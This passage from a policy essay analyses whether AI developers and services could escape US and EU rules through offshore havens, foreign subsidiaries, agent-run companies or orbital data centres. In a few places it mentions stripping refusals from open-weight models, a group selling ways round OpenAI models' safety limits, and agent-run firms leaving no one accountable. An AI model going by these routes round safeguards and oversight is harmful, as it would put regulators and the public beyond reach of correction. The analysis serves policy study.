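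The most drastic proposal, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would forbid any "person or entity" to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Its definition of superintelligence covers a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that might include models already on sale. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison.

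The US government could probably dissolve a company chartered in Delaware under such a law, but not one chartered in Bermuda. The prison sentence would be harder to escape. US authorities arrested executives of offshore betting companies when they entered the country. The founder of a forbidden AI company would have to avoid the United States and every country willing to extradite them there.

### People, companies, money and chips abroad

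Whether the ban would apply to work done abroad depends on wording Congress has not settled. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and the Supreme Court has held that general words such as "any" are not enough. The phrase "no person or entity" would therefore probably not cover an American engineer training a model in Bermuda. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Congress could extend the ban by following the federal law on atomic weapons, which expressly applies outside the United States and covers offences by American nationals there. The licences and limits in MONITOR and SAFE would need similarly clear wording to bind Americans who worked for a foreign developer.

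The United States already restricts the work its citizens can do in particular countries. Since October 2022 they have needed a licence to help make certain advanced chips in China, and some stopped working for Chinese chip companies. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, S. 321, would go further by prohibiting American developers from advancing AI capabilities within China and banning imports of Chinese AI technology, according to Steptoe (2026). The bill would not affect the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, but Congress could add them.

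A developer could move its research to a foreign subsidiary, so a limit on development would have to cover foreign subsidiaries too. American sanctions on Iran have applied to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies since 2012. American rules are harder to apply to a company with no American parent, particularly if its shareholders and staff are foreign.

Congress could also restrict funding for a developer that moves to a haven. Since January 2025, the United States has barred American investors from funding Chinese companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. A similar rule for havens would shut the developer out of the world's largest capital market, though a foreign government or investor could fund it instead.

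Chips offer the most direct control, because American export rules already apply to advanced chips after they reach other countries. A bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation, and would stop exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect people from AI's dangers (U.S. Senate, 2026). The export ban is aimed almost exactly at AI havens, since a country could no longer attract developers by having no AI law and still buy advanced American chips. The ban on superintelligence is vaguer on this point, making it American policy to use export controls and international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

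Congress could thus reach most of the chips and many of the people, companies and investors that a haven would need. But it would have to say in each law that it applies abroad, and then find out who was breaking it. congress.wiki (2025) lists a bill that would have the Commerce Department study which critical AI work is moving overseas and report within 240 days.

### Whether limits on development would create demand

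Limits on AI development could give developers a much stronger reason to use a haven than any AI law in force today does. A company can pay for a safety test and carry on, but if the law forbids it to build its next model, spending more on compliance doesn't help, and moving abroad could be worth as much as the model itself.

How strong the incentive to move abroad is depends on the limit a developer would escape. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation to include "speed limits" on AI improving itself. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If 100,000 modern chips rent for about $3 billion a year, leaving them idle for that long would cost $490 million to $740 million. That is about two and a half to four times the $190 million a year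 that a haven in a developing country would have to save the developer to justify the move.

During the wait, though, the developer could use the chips to answer customers' questions or do research with older models, so the delay would cost less than if they sat idle, perhaps so little that moving would be pointless. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't expect a modest delay to ruin the company.

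Tighter limits would change how much a company could gain by moving chips abroad. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes several, starting with a temporary pause. Another would make companies devote, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that they publish. A company with a million chips could then use only 50,000 for private research. If it placed another 100,000 in a foreign affiliate that the rule didn't cover, it could use 150,000. If the rule counted the whole group's chips, wherever they were, it could use only 55,000. As with the minimum tax on multinationals, much depends on whether the law applies to each company separately or to the whole group.

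They also suggest that companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. A developer in a haven could use its newest model at once. This would be a large advantage if AI-run research is as powerful as supporters of the limit fear, because each new model would help the developer build a better one sooner. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

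A developer would gain more from moving abroad as more of its competitors obeyed the rules. If every large developer slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, which is partly why Amodei can support a legal limit. But a single developer that escaped the limit could overtake them all. It could also keep its new model for its own research and sell nothing to Americans or Europeans, so rules that depend on market access would give it little reason to stop.

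Lifland and colleagues expect limits in the United States to slow China as well, because the American models and methods that Chinese developers could copy or steal would be less advanced. The same argument applies to a haven developer that depends on imitating the leaders, but not to a leader that moves to the haven with its researchers and methods.

A developer that moved abroad to escape American limits would still need hundreds of thousands of chips, and an American government that had just limited development at home would have strong reason to block their export. Amodei wants to keep export controls and rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. China already has its own developers, engineers and chips, so it could gain from a strict American limit even if no company moved to a haven.

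## Parts of AI that could still move to a haven

Some AI businesses could move to a haven more easily than a leading developer. An operator can run a finished model on a few dozen chips, a developer can train in a country whose copyright law allows it, and a company staffed by software might need little more than a registration. Some firms hope to put data centres in orbit, where no country has territory.

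### Running open-weight models for banned uses

Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and run it. Its developer has already paid for the training, so an operator in a haven pays only for inference. The operator can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, and the developer cannot switch it off.

Open-weight models are now nearly as good as the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points in October, two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

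*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The two are about the same size, so the hardware that runs K3 should also run K3.1 Pro. K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100 chips for $64 an hour. Newer chips have more memory, and AMD calculates that eight of its MI355X chips, which fit in one server, can hold the model. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, puts the rent for a similar server at about $27,800 a month. One server can answer at least 40 requests at once, or closer to 600 if each involves less text.

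A larger service would need more chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for commercial use, according to Northflank, a company that helps customers run such models. At DigitalOcean's price, 64 chips would cost about $2.7 million a year. If each needed 2 kilowatts, they would draw 128 kilowatts, less than half of 1 per cent of Grand Cayman's spare generating capacity. Even at the Marshall Islands' high electricity price, the power would cost about $460,000 a year. The chips' combined processing performance would be less than a quarter of the threshold at which the new American export rule requires a licence to serve Chinese companies.

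Each answer costs little to produce if the chips are busy. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a cost of $0.10 per million tokens (pieces of words), counting both those the model reads and those it writes. Lawful services can match this cost, so an offshore operator's main advantage would be its willingness to do what they refuse or are forbidden to do.

Illinois, for example, banned AI therapy in 2025. A company on a Caribbean island could buy a licence there and offer a therapy chatbot to people in Illinois. A licence fee of $100,000 a year, which Antigua once charged online casinos, would add less than 4 per cent to the cost of renting 64 chips. Like the casinos, the company would still need a way to collect money from Americans.

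### Action against offshore AI services

Governments have already tried to stop some AI services based abroad. ClothOff, which turns photos of real people into fake nudes, has its legal seat in the British Virgin Islands, and the people thought to run it are in Belarus. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and a New Jersey teenager sued it over fake images of her. By January 2026 the main app stores had removed ClothOff, but people could still use it on the web and through Telegram.

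San Francisco's city attorney had more success. In August 2024 he sued the operators of 16 similar websites, some of them outside the United States. Within a year, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000.

A closed model's owner can also act directly. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to sell access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers, along with ways to get round the models' safety limits. The group's members were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft revoked the credentials, and an American court let it seize the group's website. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Microsoft would have had no credentials to revoke.

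A company can ignore foreign AI rules without being in a small haven. The American company Clearview AI identifies faces by comparing them with billions of photographs from the internet. European privacy regulators have fined it more than €90 million. Clearview called the largest fine, from the Netherlands, unenforceable because it had no premises or customers in the EU. It sells mainly to American police forces, so it loses little by staying out of Europe.

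These cases suggest that a haven for banned AI services would have trouble finding paying customers, as HavenCo did, because operators willing to break the law don't need a licence. A company that wants to look respectable might buy one, but it would also want card payments, advertising and app store listings, which depend on companies in large markets. Governments could stop the therapy company by putting pressure on those companies, but they would have less power over an operator that took cryptocurrency and found its customers on Telegram.

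### Countries that allow training on copyrighted works

To train a model, a developer copies text and images into a dataset. Each country's copyright law generally covers only copying done on its own territory. A developer can therefore choose where to make the copies, as Google did when it scanned books in the United States.

Japan has one of the broadest exceptions. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let people use a work without permission if they don't aim to enjoy the ideas or feelings it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. The exception explicitly includes data analysis and covers commercial developers. It doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Government guidance from 2024 gives the example of copying a database sold for data analysis. A developer that trains a model specifically to reproduce an artist's pictures can't rely on the exception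 either.

Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 allows commercial copying for "computational data analysis", and a contract can't take this right away. The developer must have lawful access to the work, so it can't bypass a paywall. It also generally can't give the copies to others.

The value of these exceptions depends on the law elsewhere. American courts are still deciding when training counts as fair use. Ross Intelligence trained its legal research service on material from Westlaw, a service owned by Thomson Reuters. On 29 September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that this infringed copyright, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). Ross competed directly with Westlaw, so developers of general-purpose models may have a better defence.

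In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Singapore's copyright exception would not have helped Anthropic, because it requires lawful access. Japan's exception does not explicitly require this, though the government's guidance warns developers against using pirate sites.

The EU has tried to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training abroad. European law lets companies copy works for data analysis unless the owner has opted out. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. According to its preamble, the requirement applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place.

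Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act reaches copying done abroad. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, and the Act doesn't say that copying in Japan infringes European copyright. The AI Office can fine a provider that has no adequate copyright policy, but a French novelist probably can't use the Act to sue over copies made in Japan. The EU has therefore made such a policy a condition of selling in its market, and a developer can avoid that condition only by not selling there.

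### Getty Images v Stability AI

An English case tested what happens when a developer trains a model abroad and offers it at home. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI, claiming that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures. Getty dropped this claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, according to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

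Getty still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy". Under British law, an article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty's lawyer warned that without this rule people could copy works abroad and import the results.

The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible, so it could include a file of weights. But she held that an infringing copy must, at some point, contain a copy of the work. Training on Getty's photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never stored any of the photographs. Getty therefore lost on copyright, though it won a small part of its trademark claim because some of the model's pictures included Getty's watermarks.

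The judge also considered what would follow if she was wrong about the weights. People in Britain had downloaded versions of Stable Diffusion, perhaps millions of times, and she found that each download counted as an import. Stability's own online service brought no copy of the model into the country, because it ran the model on servers abroad and sent users only the pictures.

Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. World IP Review warned during the trial that a ruling for Getty could restrict the supply of foreign-trained models to British users. On the judge's reasoning, though, the restriction would apply only to models people download, so a developer could train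 in Japan, keep the weights there and sell access over the internet. Open-weight developers would be at a disadvantage, although their models are usually harder to control.

Other European courts may be stricter. A week after the English judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of song lyrics. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Training a model in Japan would not protect its developer from a claim about the model's output to a reader in Hungary.

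Unlike most havens, Japan and Singapore have wealthy economies, established data centres and trusted courts, so a developer could train models there without the high financing costs of a developing country. But Japan also has many authors and artists who bear some of the harm from its copyright exception, whereas the Cayman Islands had no comparable local industry to object to their tax laws. In October 2025 a group representing Japanese publishers and animation studios asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works without permission.

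### Companies run by AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing software, sending emails or placing orders. ABC News reports that Milei has proposed a "nonhuman corporation" for Argentina, a company run entirely by agents. Argentina's appeal would be as a legal seat, since the agents could run on computers anywhere.

Existing company law already partly allows a program to run a company. A Delaware corporation must have human directors, but a limited liability company can choose almost any form of management. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how someone could form such a company, write an agreement that made it follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it without human members. Critics reply that courts would probably dissolve a company with no members. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, argued in 2018 that governments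 would struggle to stop program-run companies because governments compete for company registrations. If one state banned these companies, the program could move to a company registered in another.

The Marshall Islands, which have one of the largest ship registers, offer the closest existing product. A 2022 law lets a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) register as a limited liability company. A DAO's members usually vote with digital tokens, and programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, carry out their decisions. The DAO's founding documents must state how far algorithms will manage it. A private company handles the registrations, much as an American company runs the islands' ship register. The law was written for groups of people who use software to organise themselves, and applicants must still give the registrar a human contact.

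Registration lets a DAO sign contracts and own property, and it protects the members from the organisation's debts. It doesn't protect a DAO from foreign regulators. Ooki DAO, which ran an unlicensed trading platform, had no legal seat. In 2022 the US futures regulator sued it and served the papers through a chat box on the DAO's website. A court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut the site down.

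Inference Magazine argues that companies will become more mobile as agents do more of their work. Headquarters, managers and shareholders tie a company to a place today, but agents could move from one data centre to another. Governments would then compete harder for companies by offering light regulation, cheap electricity and plenty of chips for inference. The magazine gives science as an example of the limits, since an AI system might design experiments anywhere but people would still have to carry them out in laboratories with specialised equipment. It cites the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that AI could direct untrained workers through headsets, which would make even this work easier to move.

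A company could move AI agents to another country more easily than it could move employees. If one rented DigitalOcean server ran 40 agents around the clock, each would cost about $8,300 a year. The company could move all 40 by renting a server in another country and copying the files to it. To move 40 people, it would have to find them homes and visas, and some would refuse to go.

It is less clear what the company would escape by moving. Labour law doesn't protect software, so it has no workplace rules to avoid. Product and consumer law would still apply where the customers live. Tax is a stronger motive, but a company with no employees would have trouble meeting havens' rules on local staff. If it grew large enough for the global minimum tax to apply, it would also have no payroll on which to claim an exemption.

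A company run by AI agents, with no human managers, could be a problem for prosecutors. American prosecutors could arrest the executives of offshore betting companies, but they can't arrest an agent. Someone would still have set the company up, and someone would probably receive its profits. Banks would ask who controlled it, and a cloud company could switch off its servers. But if the agents held cryptocurrency and ran an open-weight model on machines in a haven, investigators might find nobody they could arrest or compel to cooperate.

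### Data centres in orbit

Legally, a satellite resembles a ship more closely than a data centre on land does. No country can claim territory in space, and under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. If the Cayman Islands could register a satellite full of chips, no other country's inspectors could lawfully board it or turn it off.

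However, under the Registration Convention of 1975, a country that wants the fees can register a satellite only if it is a launching state, meaning one that launches the satellite, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A satellite may have several launching states, which then agree on which of them will register it. The Outer Space Treaty also requires governments to authorise and continually supervise their companies' activities in space. Flag states have a similar duty to supervise their ships.

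A launching state also takes on a risk that a flag state doesn't. Liberia doesn't have to pay when a Liberian tanker spills oil, but under the Liability Convention of 1972 a launching state must pay for damage that a satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. For damage to another satellite in orbit, it pays only if it or its companies were at fault. It remains liable after the satellite changes owners. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million. The space treaties are about physical damage, though, and probably wouldn't make a launching state pay for a cyberattack by an AI model running on its satellite.

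Small states have already found ways to earn money from satellites. In the late 1980s Tonga applied for 16 orbital positions, received fewer, and rented some of them to foreign companies. In 2021 Rwanda applied for radio frequencies for more than 300,000 satellites on behalf of a foreign start-up. These states sold a place in an international queue, which is fairly similar to selling the right to fly a ship's flag.

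But a haven would need another country to launch its satellites, and few countries have rockets. If a Cayman company used a SpaceX rocket in Florida, the United States would also be a launching state, and American officials would review the payload before launch. Using another country's rocket may not be enough to avoid American control. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four small satellites from India after the US communications regulator had refused permission. The regulator couldn't bring the satellites back, but it still had authority over the company, which agreed to pay $900,000.

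So far companies have sent only small experiments into orbit. China launched 12 satellites with AI processors in May 2025. The American start-up Starcloud launched one H100 in November 2025 and later used it to train a very small language model. *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Google launched a refrigerator-sized prototype with four of its AI chips on 1 October 2026. The single server that can hold Kimi K3 has twice as many chips.

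Investors are funding larger plans. Starcloud raised another $250 million in August at a $2.3 billion valuation (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). SpaceX has designed a 150-kilowatt satellite called AI1, though Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) calls its economics unproven. On paper, one AI1 satellite could power the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for serving Kimi K3. Powering the computers at Colossus 2 would take about 8,300 of these satellites.

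The companies want to put data centres in orbit mainly to get sunlight and avoid local opposition. Maxwell links Google's test to that opposition. These companies are American, launch from the United States, and need American chips and radio licences for their satellites. For now, a data centre in orbit would be under closer American control than one in Malaysia.

### How the activities compare on the seven conditions

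None of these activities meets the conditions for a successful haven as fully as Cayman funds did, and each has a different weakness.

| Condition | Open-weight models for banned uses | Training on copyrighted works | Companies run by AI agents | Data centres in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat separate from activity | Yes: customers and even servers can be elsewhere | No: the copying must happen in the country with the exception | Yes | Yes |
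| Recognition by other states | No: a local licence doesn't legalise sales abroad | Partly: England has accepted a foreign-trained model, but the EU sets conditions | Unclear | Yes, if the registering country is a launching state |
| Little capital stuck there | Yes: operators can rent chips by the month | Partly: a developer can rent chips or build | Yes | Yes: the satellite is in space |
| Large fees, harm elsewhere | Partly: harm elsewhere, but few likely buyers | Partly: local authors also lose | Possibly, for a very small state | Partly: the haven could owe damages |
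| Trusted courts | Barely needed | Yes in Japan and Singapore | Partly: needed for disputes over property | Partly: lenders would want them |
| Tolerance by a large state | No | Yes so far | Unclear | Only with a launching country's consent |
| Strict rule worth escaping | Yes | Yes for some works, though American law is unsettled | Weak: companies can already use agents | Weak: the main obstacles are power and permits on land |

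The entries for companies run by agents are the least certain because they depend on whether foreign courts and banks would deal with a company that has no people in charge.
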